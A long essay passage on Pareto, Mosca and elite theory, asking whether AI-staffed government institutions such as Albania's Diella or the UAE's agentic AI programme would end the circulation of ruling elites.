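# The Circulation of Elites and Whether AI-Staffed Institutions Would End It

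## What the circulation of elites means and what an AI-staffed institution is

The circulation of elites is the replacement of the members of a ruling class, either gradually, as outsiders join it, or suddenly, when rivals drive it out. Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist, named the process. He founded elite theory with the Italian jurist Gaetano Mosca (1858–1941) and the German-born sociologist Robert Michels (1876–1936). The theory holds that a minority rules every society, whatever its constitution, and that no such minority lasts.

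The rulers those three men wrote about all depended on other people to collect their taxes, command their troops and keep their files. Governments have now begun to hand parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). Even if ruling groups have always lost their place to others in the end, they might keep it once machines do the work of their staff. The argument that they would keep it has four premises: staff could no longer desert their rulers, rulers would no longer need able outsiders, the people shut out could no longer unseat them, and death and succession would no longer break continuity. Testing any of these premises requires agreeing on what has to change hands for circulation to have happened, and on how much of an institution's work machines have to do for it to count as AI-staffed.

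### Persons, groups and regimes

A ruling class (Pareto's "governing elite") is the minority that holds political power in a society and fills its commanding offices. Its members are the ministers, generals, senior judges, party leaders and heads of the main state agencies. Wealth or talent alone does not make someone a member. Pareto used "elite" on its own more broadly, for the people who score highest in any branch of activity, so a great surgeon can belong to an elite without belonging to the ruling class.

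Turnover at the top can mean a change of persons, as when a new minister takes over a department. It can mean a change of groups, as when merchants replace landowners in the most important offices. Or it can mean a change of regime, where the rules for getting and holding office change, as when a republic replaces a monarchy. Each can happen without the others, but the French Revolution brought all three within a few years, which is one reason people confuse them.

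In January 1957 Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister and Harold Macmillan succeeded him. Both were Conservatives who had gone to school at Eton, and the Crown and Parliament carried on as before.

The House of Lords is an example of a change of groups. Land had long been the usual qualification for a peerage, but from the 1880s prime ministers gave more and more peerages to men from industry and finance. The brewer Michael Bass became a peer in 1886 and the arms manufacturer William Armstrong in 1887. This brought in new people, but no sitting lord had to give up his place for Bass or Armstrong, and the constitution stayed the same.

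In Uzbekistan, by contrast, the regime changed in 1991 but largely the same people ran it. Islam Karimov had run the Soviet republic as first secretary of its Communist Party since 1989. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the one-party republic became an independent state with an elected presidency. Karimov won the election that December, kept much of the old party apparatus around him, and stayed in office until he died in 2016.

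Elite theory is mostly about groups. Individual rulers change in every system, including hereditary monarchy, because people die, so a new ruler is weak evidence that the ruling group has changed. A change of regime is more dramatic, but it may also leave the same ruling class in power, as Karimov's career shows.

Groups are harder to define than persons or regimes, though, and how much circulation a historian finds depends on how he sorts people. If he sorts British cabinets by party, the ruling class changes at many elections, but if he sorts them by school, it changes far more slowly. Present-day research shows a similar pattern. *Taking Stock* (Ajdacic, Schoenberger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 empirical articles on elites that leading sociology journals published between 2000 and 2024. Studies of nationality tended to emphasise shifts in who the elite were, while studies of kinship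 and class more often examined continuity. Both can be right about the same people, because a company board may fill up with foreigners who all come from rich families.

The review is better evidence on slow recruitment than on sudden displacement. About 45% of its articles concern the United States or the United Kingdom, neither of which changed its regime in the period, and only a handful deal with unusual subjects such as military elites. Ajdacic and colleagues also separate change within elites (who they are) from change by elites (what they do to the rest of society). Circulation is change within elites, so a ruling class may transform a country without circulating if it remains closed to everyone else.

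A workable rule is to count a group as new when its members' power has a different basis from the incumbents' and they could not have entered the elite on the old terms. That basis may be a kind of property, a profession, a party, a religion or a region. Bass and Armstrong meet this test, but Macmillan does not.

### Mobility and elections

Social mobility is the movement of people between positions anywhere in a society. If a miner's daughter becomes a teacher, she has moved up, but the ruling class has not changed. A country can have a lot of social mobility, with incomes and education rising for most families, while the same few hundred people hold its highest offices. Conversely, a junta of obscure colonels can replace an entire ruling class overnight and barely change the results of a national survey of occupations.

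Parties can alternate in office without much circulation of elites. In Spain from 1885, the Conservatives of Antonio Cánovas and the Liberals of Práxedes Sagasta took turns in office by agreement, and local bosses arranged the election results to fit. Both parties came from much the same propertied and professional upper class, so decades of changing governments and ministers brought very little circulation. Elections can, however, bring outsiders to power. The British general election of December 1923 led to the first Labour government, which put former miners, a railwayman and an iron moulder in charge of ministries. Circulation depends on whether the winners come from outside the existing elite, which a count of changes of government does not show.

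### What would count as an end

Circulation has ended if no group outside the present ruling class can ever enter it or replace it. This condition is strict because every route to power must be permanently closed, including routes nobody is using now. Individual rulers can still change, since children may succeed parents and protégés may succeed patrons. The regime can change too, provided the same group ends up in power.

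Anything less only slows circulation. Members of the ruling class might hold office for forty years instead of ten, or admit one newcomer where they used to admit twenty, or block coups while leaving marriage, purchase and foreign conquest open. Venice shows how far this can go. In 1297 the republic restricted its Great Council to a set of families, and membership soon became hereditary. This was closure, a refusal in law or in practice to admit outsiders, and few ruling classes have kept it up longer. Even so, the council admitted thirty new families in 1381 to reward them for their help in a war with Genoa. From 1646, needing money for another war, it sold entry for 100,000 ducats a family. In 1797 Napoleon Bonaparte's army ended the republic. Five centuries of closure had made entry rare and expensive but not impossible, and the council's admission rules could not protect the ruling families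 from foreign conquest.

No period of stable rule, however long, can prove that circulation has ended, because a single later entry by an outsider would disprove it. Anyone who claims that AI would end circulation therefore has to argue from causes, by identifying the ways outsiders have gained power and showing what would close each one. Closing three routes out of four would slow circulation but not end it.

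A weaker claim, which is easier to defend, is that AI-staffed institutions would produce lock-in, a state in which an important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. A ruling class could achieve lock-in and still fail the strict test, so evidence for a long delay is not evidence for an end. The weaker claim still needs its own assessment, because a delay of a thousand years might as well be an end to the people living under it.

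### Degrees of AI staffing

An AI-staffed institution is an organisation in which AI systems do most of the work that officials, officers or managers once did, while a person or rule still sets its aims. Its controllers are the people whose instructions the AI staff follow.

The definition relies on an old distinction in the study of government. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe politics as who decides, who makes the rules and how those people are selected, and administration as the choices, actions and institutions that carry government out. In an AI-staffed institution, machines handle the administration while people keep the politics. Bullock and colleagues call the two aspects "indistinct", which makes the definition difficult to apply. An official who decides which firms to audit, or whose permit application can wait, exercises discretion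 and so holds a small share of political power, which moves elsewhere when the job is automated.

How much of it moves depends on the degree of staffing:

1. AI advises. The system analyses and recommends. Officials decide, do the rest of the work, and may ignore what it recommends.
2. AI drafts and a person signs. The system prepares the decision itself, such as a tax assessment or a posting order, which takes effect only when an official approves it.
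3. AI decides within limits. The system issues decisions without approval case by case, inside bounds that people have set on money, subject or severity. People handle appeals and exceptions.
4. AI runs the office. The system deals with the cases, the exceptions and the daily management. People set the aims and can alter or stop the system.

An office becomes AI-staffed in the full sense once most of its work reaches the last two degrees. Work that officials sign is hard to classify, because an official who reads each draft and sends one in ten back is still doing a job, while one who approves four hundred an hour is a formality. The share of drafts that officials refuse and the time they have for each would show the difference, which an organisation chart will not.

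These distinctions concern an AI system's authority, not its intelligence. Bullock and colleagues are mainly interested in AI that performs at or above the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The law could limit such a system to giving advice, while a crude one might decide thousands of cases a day. They also cite an evaluation of a fraud-detection model in a tax department. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the model had almost no authority, since the department had no clear procedure for acting on its flags and so followed up late and inconsistently.

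### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to give an AI system high office is Albania's. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in folk costume, as minister for public procurement. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, he promised that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella". If carried out literally, that would be at least the third degree of staffing, in a part of government that handles large sums and has long drawn complaints of corruption.

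The legal arrangement was more modest. A decree issued the same month made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating Diella, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*. AI World pointed out that the constitution's provisions on appointing ministers don't mention an AI minister. Rama also qualified the promise, saying in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions.

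Diella does the work of a help desk and a spokesman. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it guides citizens to the service they need. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, wrote in February that it was still a chatbot. An IT expert she interviewed said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella has also addressed parliament from a large screen and presented the government's procurement reform in a video message, which 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covered as an appearance by the minister.

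A year later, AI had still not taken over procurement. On 7 October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported a minister's statement that the use of AI in public tenders would start that autumn. In a 2026 speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the state was ready to begin building its new electronic procurement system. Under the plan, Diella would assemble a file on each bidding company from more than 40 public registers and oversee the steps from technical specifications to the evaluation of offers. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. If the government builds what Rama described, tenders will reach the second degree.

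In the same speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated without prior notice had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the year before he spoke. Diella did not cause that fall, since by the minister's account AI was not yet used in tendering.

In December 2025, Shehu reports, a special court put senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged corruption, which reportedly centres on tenders for digital infrastructure. El País identified two of them as Diella's designers. The allegations against them may prove unfounded, but the case shows that an AI minister still has human officials who build it, run it and buy its equipment.

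### The United Arab Emirates' target

A much larger programme began in the United Arab Emirates on 23 April 2026. WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, set out a plan to move half of government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions rather than only answer questions. The stated purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would also judge ministers and directors general by how fast they adopted the technology, which gives them all a reason to overstate their progress.

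Most of what followed in the spring was preparation. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services, put each minister or agency head in charge of a team, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Training on that scale suggests that the government was not about to do without its officials. The first agents appeared on 20 May, and The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes their duties. One supports procurement teams, another improves data checks in tax audits, and a third finds information for customer service staff. The fourth manages IT services and helps technicians with faults, and is the only one described as doing anything close to making decisions alone.

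In September the UAE Cabinet acquired a set of 32 specialised AI assistants to advise it. They analyse draft policies and laws, compare them with past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The assistants only advise, but they do so at a very high level, and a minister with little time may come to rely on them. At the same meeting, the Cabinet reviewed more than 308 million digital government transactions from the past year, but that total covers online services in general and doesn't show how many decisions AI made.

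Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian summary of a WAM report, says that the first phase of the UAE's project to expand agentic AI in government is complete. That phase consisted of training, assessing existing services and tasks, and choosing priorities. Some of the projects that ministries proposed are due to go into operation in the next phase.

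The wording of the target had meanwhile softened. In April the aim had been autonomous decision-making. When the Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (WAM, 2026) gave the aim as models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. The change may be no more than drafting, but under the new wording a service would count towards the 50% whether AI supports an official or replaces him. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant through which the public will deal with government, due in March 2027. Two days later, the government named the first 17 companies to join FedAI, the platform on which its agencies are to develop and run their AI agents (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

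Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company in the country, had drawn the same distinction in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thought 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones in high volume, but saw trust, governance and accountability as constraints on full autonomy in complex areas. That seems right for the first seven months, when the Emirates had working tools that advise and assist, and a target for the rest. Counting the decisions that agents issued without an official's approval, and the number that officials later reversed, would show whether the third degree had arrived, which targets for training, speed and coverage cannot show.

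### Armies and firms

Armed forces and companies let machines decide within limits well before 2025, though for narrow tasks. These older cases show what the higher degrees look like, but they don't measure how far staff work had passed to AI by late 2026. The Phalanx gun, in service on American warships since 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without a further command once the crew has switched it to automatic. A US Department of Defense directive reissued in January 2023 requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve every shot. But automatic guns do the job of artillerymen, while officers plan, give orders, post and promote people, and judge whether a unit will obey. An army with automatic guns and human officers is therefore not AI-staffed in the sense relevant to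 the argument.

Bullock and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those who used AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average, and their work was over 40% higher in quality, but they did worse on tasks beyond the system's abilities. The models were several generations older than those of 2026, so the numbers are out of date. The consultants were still responsible for the work.

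Ride-hailing companies have gone further in automating management. For more than a decade, their software has assigned jobs to drivers and set fares without a supervisor approving each one. Executives choose the software's objectives and can change them overnight. The drivers are still people, and they can log off if they dislike the terms.

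## Pareto: ruling groups lose the abilities that brought them to power

Pareto attributed the fall of ruling groups to changes in the kind of people in them. In his account, a group wins power because its members are ready to fight and loyal to one another. It loses power when few of its members still have those qualities and enough outsiders do. Mosca instead attributed the fall of ruling groups to changes in society's need for the services they provide.

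Pareto reached this view in middle age. He had been a liberal who wrote against tariffs and military spending. Around 1900, he gave up trying to persuade anyone. In a 1907 letter, excerpted in the encyclopedia entry *Pareto, Vilfredo*, he described his earlier reasoning as logical clothing for beliefs that were really emotional.

Pareto set out an early version of the theory in a 1900 essay, later translated as *The Rise and Fall of the Elites*. A declining elite, he wrote, becomes gentler and less able to defend itself, yet it keeps taking other people's property, often more than before. He had in mind the European middle class, which he thought voted itself tariffs and subsidies while it flinched from strikers. The rising elite were the leaders of the workers' movement. They promised to free everyone, but he expected them to rule in their own interest if they won.

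Pareto sets out the full theory in his *Treatise on General Sociology* (1916), a work of 2,612 numbered paragraphs that came out in English in 1935 as *The Mind and Society*. The core of the theory is in paragraphs 2026 to 2059, and the main passages on force and cunning are between 2170 and 2190.

### Scores and offices

Pareto defined the elite by ability. In paragraph 2027 he imagines grading everyone in their branch of activity, as in a school examination. The best lawyer gets 10 and a lawyer without clients gets 1. Morals don't count, so a swindler who cheats many people and stays out of prison gets 8 or more, while a thief who snatches silver from a restaurant and is caught gets 1. *The circulation of the élites* (2025), an online copy of a 1943 chapter by the American political writer James Burnham, quotes this passage at length. The people with the highest marks make up the elite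 in Pareto's broad sense (2031). Those of them who play a considerable part in government, directly or indirectly, are the governing elite, and the rest are the non-governing elite (2032).

There is no examination in governing, however, so Pareto used labels instead (2035). He counted anyone who holds high office as a member of the governing elite, except those who got there without the matching qualities, and he admitted that politics has many such exceptions (2036). A man can rarely practise as an engineer without knowing some engineering, but he can inherit the money and connections that lead to a seat in a senate.

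In the *Treatise*, "governing elite" means both the people who are good at ruling and the people who hold office. Pareto argues that a ruling class decays as these two groups diverge and more of its members hold offices they could not have won. Showing that this is happening requires measuring how well office-holders can rule, and Pareto never explained how to do that.

### Foxes and lions

The abilities that matter most in Pareto's theory are dispositions more than skills. He thought that most conduct comes from feeling and that people supply the reasons afterwards. He called the lasting dispositions residues and the reasons derivations. One of his examples is the rites that people in many countries have performed to raise or calm storms, crediting the results to pagan gods, demons or Christian saints. The rites outlived each explanation, so Pareto concluded that the explanations did not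 keep them going.

Pareto sorted residues into six classes, but his theory of elites depends almost entirely on two of them. Class I is the disposition to combine things in new ways, as people do when they invent, speculate and make deals. Class II is the disposition to preserve existing ties, such as those to a family, a church or a nation. Following Machiavelli, he compared people strong in Class I to foxes and people strong in Class II to lions. Foxes govern by persuasion, bribery and fraud. They adapt quickly, plan for the near future and are usually bad at using force. Lions are cautious with money, distrust novelty and will fight for their group.

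Paragraph 2178 explains how foxes come to recruit foxes. Suppose strikers occupy a railway station, and a minister who dislikes bloodshed buys them off. The deal works, so the official who arranged it gets promoted. A colleague who wanted to send in the police now looks like a liability, and his career stalls. After twenty years of such promotions, hardly anyone at the top has ever ordered the use of force, and the people willing to order it have gone elsewhere. *Carl Friedrich and the Cancellation of Pareto* (Turner, 2023) quotes a description of this change, in which governmental authority passes "from the lions to the foxes".

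Lions also prefer their own kind, and in Sparta they excluded everyone else. Its citizens trained for war and treated innovation as a crime. They defeated Athens in the Peloponnesian War but could not adapt when warfare changed, and Thebes broke their power at Leuctra in 371 BC. In *The circulation of the élites*, Burnham uses Sparta to show that a group can have too little of Class I.

Most conquerors avoid Sparta's mistake, because a state at peace needs people who can raise taxes, manage trade and bargain with rivals. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Pareto's Theory on Cycles of Elite Succession*, the historian H. Stuart Hughes describes how the strong men who seize power try to adjust by developing guile and admitting qualified outsiders. Lions let foxes in because they need them, but foxes see no need for lions until someone attacks, and by then it may be too late.

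### How a revolution builds up

According to Pareto, a governing elite normally changes slowly and continuously, like a river (2056). Families rise from below and bring new vigour, while families that have lost it drop out (2054). If either movement stops, incapable people accumulate at the top and capable ones at the bottom (2055). Revolutions come when those at the top shrink from using force and those below are willing to use it (2057).

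Pareto gives the simplest form of the argument in paragraph 2190, where A is the governing class and B is the subject class. If A takes in the most intelligent people in the country, B has little hope of outwitting it. If A combined that intelligence with force, Pareto wrote, "the dominion of the A's would be perpetual". He thought this rarely happens, because only a few individuals have both talents and most people who rely on their wits become less fit to fight. A therefore becomes more cunning while the capacity for violence builds up in B. B then lacks only leaders who can plan, and these usually come from dissatisfied members of A.

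Marshall (2026), reviewing Barbieri's book on Pareto, describes this as an equilibrium model. Too much of Class I in the elite disturbs the balance, and the public's Class II feelings drive a violent correction.

In this model, recruitment removes possible leaders from the opposition and can restore the ruling group's capacity for force. A government of foxes gets only the first benefit, because it promotes clever people from below and turns away belligerent ones. Such a government is very hard to overthrow while it keeps taking in the clever (2180), whereas a humanitarian aristocracy that admits nobody is the least secure of all (2179). But an open government can still grow weaker for decades if it admits only one type of person. Pareto's claim that steady recruitment prevents revolution therefore holds only if the recruits include people who can fight.

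Pareto also thought that a ruling class that has lost the will to use force could delay its fall for years by buying off its opponents with money and using up the respect that earlier generations earned (2059). The late Roman emperors gave the barbarians gold and titles. Louis XVI made one concession after another until the monarchy had no authority left to give up. Because such concessions work at first, rulers assume they can keep making them forever.

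Pareto supported all this by writing that "History is a graveyard of aristocracies" (paragraph 2053) and that very few English noble families could trace their descent from the companions of William the Conqueror. This is weak evidence of decay. If a quarter of titled families left no surviving son in each generation, only about 6% of the original titles would remain after ten generations, even if every heir had been as able as the founder. Sparta's citizens fell from perhaps 8,000 at the time of the Persian invasion to fewer than 1,500 by Leuctra, and a closed group that shrinks at that rate will lose battles whatever its members' dispositions. Pareto said that aristocracies decay in quality as well as number (2054), but the extinction of titles is evidence only of the decline in number.

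### Rome from the Republic to Byzantium

Rome is the main historical case in the last chapter of the *Treatise*. When Rome conquered Italy, its governing class consisted of landowners who commanded the armies and kept up the ancestral rites, which made them lions in Pareto's sense. The class was not completely closed, since plebeians could hold the consulship from 367 BC and Rome gave citizenship to freed slaves and to many of the peoples it defeated.

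Overseas conquest then brought in far more money than before. Senators were not supposed to bid for state contracts, so tax collection and army supply went to the knights, the wealthy order below the Senate. In Pareto's scheme, the knights were the ancient counterpart of the speculators of his own day, and their rise strengthened Class I in the elite. Meanwhile, the legions were running short of small farmers. By the end of the second century BC, generals were enlisting landless volunteers who looked to their commander for pay and a plot of land. Rival commanders fought each other with these armies until Augustus defeated the last of his opponents in 31 BC.

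The early emperors took control of most of the legions but let the Senate keep its prestige. For two centuries elites circulated quickly, as men from the provinces and from undistinguished families rose to the top. Vespasian, a tax collector's son, became emperor in AD 69, and Trajan, who came from Spain, in 98. But the wealthy classes of Italy now did little of the fighting. Professional soldiers did most of it, and more and more of them came from the frontier provinces. In the 260s the emperor Gallienus is said to have barred senators from military command, and by then Rome's wealthy class had education and high office but almost no military force of its own.

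Pareto called what followed crystallisation. Laws of the late third and fourth centuries tied tenant farmers and their sons to the land, bakers and shippers and their sons to their trades, and town councillors and their sons to their councils. Pareto treated this as one phase of a general alternation between free initiative and rigidity. The western empire passed to the leaders of barbarian armies in the fifth century, while the eastern half survived as the Byzantine Empire. In the final paragraph of the *Treatise* (2612), which Turner quotes in full, Pareto warned that Europe had turned from freedom towards planning and that Byzantium showed how far it might go.

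The story fits the theory well until about 235. Over the next fifty years the army made and killed more than twenty emperors, and the winners were increasingly hard soldiers of low birth from the Balkans, among them Aurelian and Diocletian. This was a successful revolt of the lions, as Pareto's model predicts. The new men restored the empire's strength for a time, as the theory says they should, but instead of opening it up they issued many of the laws that tied people to their fathers' occupations. Rapid circulation at the top coincided with rigidity at the bottom, though Pareto treated the two as opposites.

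The laws may also have been less effective than they look. In *Social Mobility and the Theodosian Code* (1964), Ramsay MacMullen argued that emperors repeated the laws so often because people kept evading them. The eastern empire, which had the same laws and much the same kind of officials, lasted nearly a thousand years longer than the western one. The east was richer and its capital was far harder to take, which explains the difference better than residues do.

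### Recognising decay before the fall

Critics have objected since the 1930s that Pareto inferred residues from the conduct he used them to explain. If a government negotiates with rioters, he concludes that it is rich in Class I residues, then uses those residues to explain the negotiation. Ellsworth Faris, in *An Estimate of Pareto*, complained that Pareto failed to define his terms exactly, used the idea of instinct uncritically, and assumed that social classes differ by heredity. Shapiro (2023), in *Residues and Derivations*, raises a different problem. Pareto wanted residues to be stable elements that a science could classify, but he also described them as changing under the influence of ideologies and circumstances. If residues change with events, they can't be a fixed basis for explaining those events.

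A reasonable reply to the charge of circularity is that psychologists also infer dispositions from behaviour, which is harmless if they use one set of actions to predict another. Someone could classify a ruling class by its members' careers, marriages and religious practice, and then predict how it will behave in a crisis ten years later. Pareto never did this systematically. In *Pareto's Problem*, Adair–Toteff (2022) defends him on other grounds, arguing that sociologists have misunderstood his aim and reading the *Treatise* as an analysis of human behaviour. That may be a fairer description of the book, but it doesn't supply the measurements Pareto lacked.

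It is easy to call a ruling class decadent after it has fallen. An early reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review noticed that Pareto called anyone he despised a "fanatic humanitarian mystic", from Louis XVI to the politicians who governed England before the First World War. Those English politicians are a good test, because Pareto classified them before he could know the outcome. They proved willing to use force. In 1914 they took the country into a war that killed some 700,000 British servicemen, and in 1916 they introduced conscription. Britain was on the winning side.

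Russia poses the opposite problem for the theory. Troops shot down demonstrators in St Petersburg in January 1905, and the government hanged hundreds of rebels over the next two years. In February 1917 Nicholas II again ordered the army to suppress the crowds in the capital. Soldiers fired on the crowds on 26 February, but the next day whole regiments mutinied. The tsar was as willing as ever to use force, but his troops would no longer carry out his orders. Pareto's model deals mainly with the character of those who give such orders, and much less with those who must carry them out.

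Pareto's theory fits Italy better. In 1900 he had described a governing class that would not fight and a rising elite that would. In October 1922, as Fascist squads converged on Rome, the prime minister, Luigi Facta, drafted a decree of martial law. The king refused to sign it, although the army could probably have dispersed the marchers, and Benito Mussolini became prime minister without a battle. Mussolini was a former socialist editor who led a violent following, much like the leaders Pareto had described. Pareto foresaw how liberal Italy would fall, but he expected the workers' movement to replace it, and the Fascists destroyed that movement.

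The theory is easy to apply to nearly any troubled country. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) presents the contemporary United States as a "disturbingly neat fit". That may be true, but almost every large state has some rulers who bargain too much and some opponents who like violence, so such a fit is weak evidence for the theory unless someone has specified in advance what would not fit.

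### Friedrich's attack

Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, did much to damage Pareto's reputation in America. In *The New Belief in the Common Man* (1942) he accused Pareto of anti-democratic propaganda. He accepted much of what Pareto said about the past but denied that it applied to democracies. He argued that democracies had no governing elite, only people with superior skill at particular tasks and leaders whose outlook matched the majority's. Abraham Lincoln was his example of a common man who rose to lead.

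He also objected that no valid standard exists for performance in governing. A chess player has a record of wins, but two observers who agree on every fact about a prime minister may still disagree about whether he governed well. In the 1960s Friedrich added that a group counts as a governing elite only if it is cohesive and has a team spirit.

Turner thinks the attack misrepresented Pareto and served Friedrich's own interests. Friedrich belonged to a circle of Harvard professors who were moving into government, which gave him a strong motive to deny that such people formed a ruling class. Turner also answers Friedrich's arguments. Pareto said he was describing elites, not recommending them. He never claimed that they were cohesive, and foxes fall partly because they don't stick together. Above all, Friedrich's own books place officials at the core of the modern state, with wide discretion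 and no need to win votes. If a democracy has such officials, it is hard to see what Friedrich meant by saying it has no governing elite.

The point about officials seems to refute Friedrich's denial. His motives matter less, since someone with a stake in the question can still be right. His objection about standards still stands, because Pareto's definition requires the scores that Friedrich says nobody can assign.

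Their disagreement over Lincoln shows how much room that leaves for interpretation. In Turner's retelling, Lincoln confirms the theory because he was an outsider whose followers, hardened by the Civil War, replaced the foxes who had failed to settle the question of slavery. But Lincoln had been a railway lawyer, a state legislator and a skilled party manager, all occupations of a fox, and he then waged the bloodiest war in American history. Pareto would probably have called him one of the few who were both fox and lion, but an observer in 1860 could not have known that.

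### How fast families lose their place

Pareto wrote in paragraph 2025 that circulation among the classes is "exceedingly rapid" in modern civilised countries. Historians can test that claim without measuring residues, and the economic historian Gregory Clark has done so using surnames, most fully in *The Son Also Rises* (2014).

Clark starts with a rare surname, or a set of them, whose holders were once unusually successful. He divides the name's share of an elite, such as students at Oxford and Cambridge, by its share of the population. If 5% of the people with a certain name reach the top 1% of society, the name is five times over-represented. On a bell curve, that puts its holders' average status about 0.68 standard deviations above the mean. If 3.5% of them reach the top 1% a generation later, the average is about 0.51. Dividing 0.51 by 0.68 gives 0.75, the share of the original advantage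 that lasted for one generation. Clark calls this the persistence rate, which runs from 0, if children inherit none of the advantage, to 1, if they inherit all of it.

Studies that compare parents with their own children usually find correlations between 0.2 and 0.6 for income or education. In *Surnames and Social Mobility in England, 1170–2012* (2014) Clark and Neil Cummins found persistence of 0.70 to 0.90 and little change over the centuries. Clark explains the difference by luck. Suppose that a person's income, *y*, equals an underlying status, *x*, plus an accidental part, *u*, and that only *x* passes to the children, at the rate *b*:

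*y* = *x* + *u*, and *x*(child) = *b* · *x*(parent) + a random term.

The accidents make the correlation between parents' and children's incomes lower than *b*. If accidents account for a little under half of the variation in income, a true persistence of 0.75 appears as a correlation of 0.4. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels the accidents and leaves *x*.

The choice between 0.4 and 0.75 makes a great difference over several generations. Take a group of families that starts two standard deviations above the average, roughly the top 2% of society:

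| Generations later | Advantage left if persistence is 0.4 | Advantage left if persistence is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

At 0.4 the families are ordinary within a century, but at 0.75 they are still about three times as common in the top 1% as in the whole population after five generations (roughly 150 years). Clark found that Norman surnames remained slightly over-represented at Oxford and Cambridge many centuries after the Conquest. This is consistent with Pareto's remark about the Conqueror's companions, because a noble title can die out while younger branches carry on the name.

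Several researchers think the method overstates persistence. Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan, in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (2018), showed that surname averages measure persistence between groups, which can be much higher than persistence between parents and children. People who share a surname may also share a religion, region or ethnic background, and if employers favour that background for a century, the surname's average status stays high even where individual families rise and fall quickly. Kelly Vosters tested Clark's explanation on American families in *Is the Simple Law of Mobility Really a Law?* (2018). She combined several measures of parents' status to reduce the effect of luck, and persistence hardly rose above the usual estimates. Sebastian Braun and Jan Stuhler (2018) studied German families over several generations and estimated underlying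 persistence at about 0.6, higher than most studies of parents and children suggest but lower than Clark's range.

Clark replied with data on individuals, which avoid the problem with surname averages. In *The inheritance of social status* (2023), he used a family tree of 422,374 English people born over four centuries and found that each generation of distance between relatives reduced their similarity only to 0.79 of its previous value. The data cover one country, though, and a tree assembled from genealogies may over-represent families that kept good records. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 for underlying status seems defensible, and even 0.6 is hard to reconcile with "exceedingly rapid".

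The dispute matters less for Pareto than for someone asking about a child's chances. He was interested in how long a set of families keeps its position, and a group average is a fair measure of that. High persistence also leaves room for many newcomers. If status follows a bell curve with a persistence of 0.75 and families are of equal size, the children of the top 1% fill only about a third of the top 1% in the next generation, and outsiders fill the rest. A ruling class could therefore replace most of its members every thirty years, as in Pareto's image of the river, while the old families remained far more common in it than chance would predict.

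China provides the hardest test, because its revolution set out to destroy the old elite. A few surnames cover much of the population there, so Yu Hao and Clark, in *Social Mobility in China, 1645–2012* (2012), used rare surnames from particular districts that were over-represented among successful candidates in the imperial examinations. The same names were still over-represented among recent professors, company chairmen and central government officials. Persistence was in the high range Clark reports for other countries, both before and under Communist rule. The objection about shared backgrounds applies here too, since the districts were prosperous. But Alesina, Seror, Yang and colleagues, in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), traced families rather than surnames, and found that grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned about 16% more than other people.

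China's 1949 revolution completely replaced the group in power and changed the basis of power, which makes it circulation of the most drastic kind. Yet the displaced families recovered within two generations, despite losing their land and often family members. That counts against the idea that the old elite fell because its families had lost their abilities, since such families would not have recovered so quickly. It doesn't refute Pareto's argument about foxes and lions, because professorships and company chairmanships reward a fox's talents, and these families may have lost only their readiness to fight.

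## Mosca and Michels: ruling classes last while their services are needed

The recovery of China's old families is hard to explain with Pareto's theory but easier with Gaetano Mosca's. Mosca held that a ruling class keeps power by supplying something its society needs, such as military command, religious authority or knowledge of the law. When the need disappears, or other people can meet it, the class falls, even if its members are as able as their grandfathers.

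Mosca, a jurist from Palermo, published his first book on government in 1884, when he was in his mid-twenties. Martinelli (2022), in *Gaetano Mosca's Political Theories*, dates the three editions of his main work, *Elementi di scienza politica*, to 1896, 1923 and 1939. The argument that ruling classes last while their services are needed dates from the first edition. In the 1923 edition, after years in parliament, Mosca added a second part that is friendlier to representative government. The English translation of the combined work is titled *The Ruling Class*.

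### What gives a minority its power

Mosca argued that minorities rule because they are organised. A hundred men who act together can beat a thousand who don't, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time. Coordination gets harder as numbers grow, so he thought the rulers of a large state could be a smaller share of its people than the rulers of a small one.

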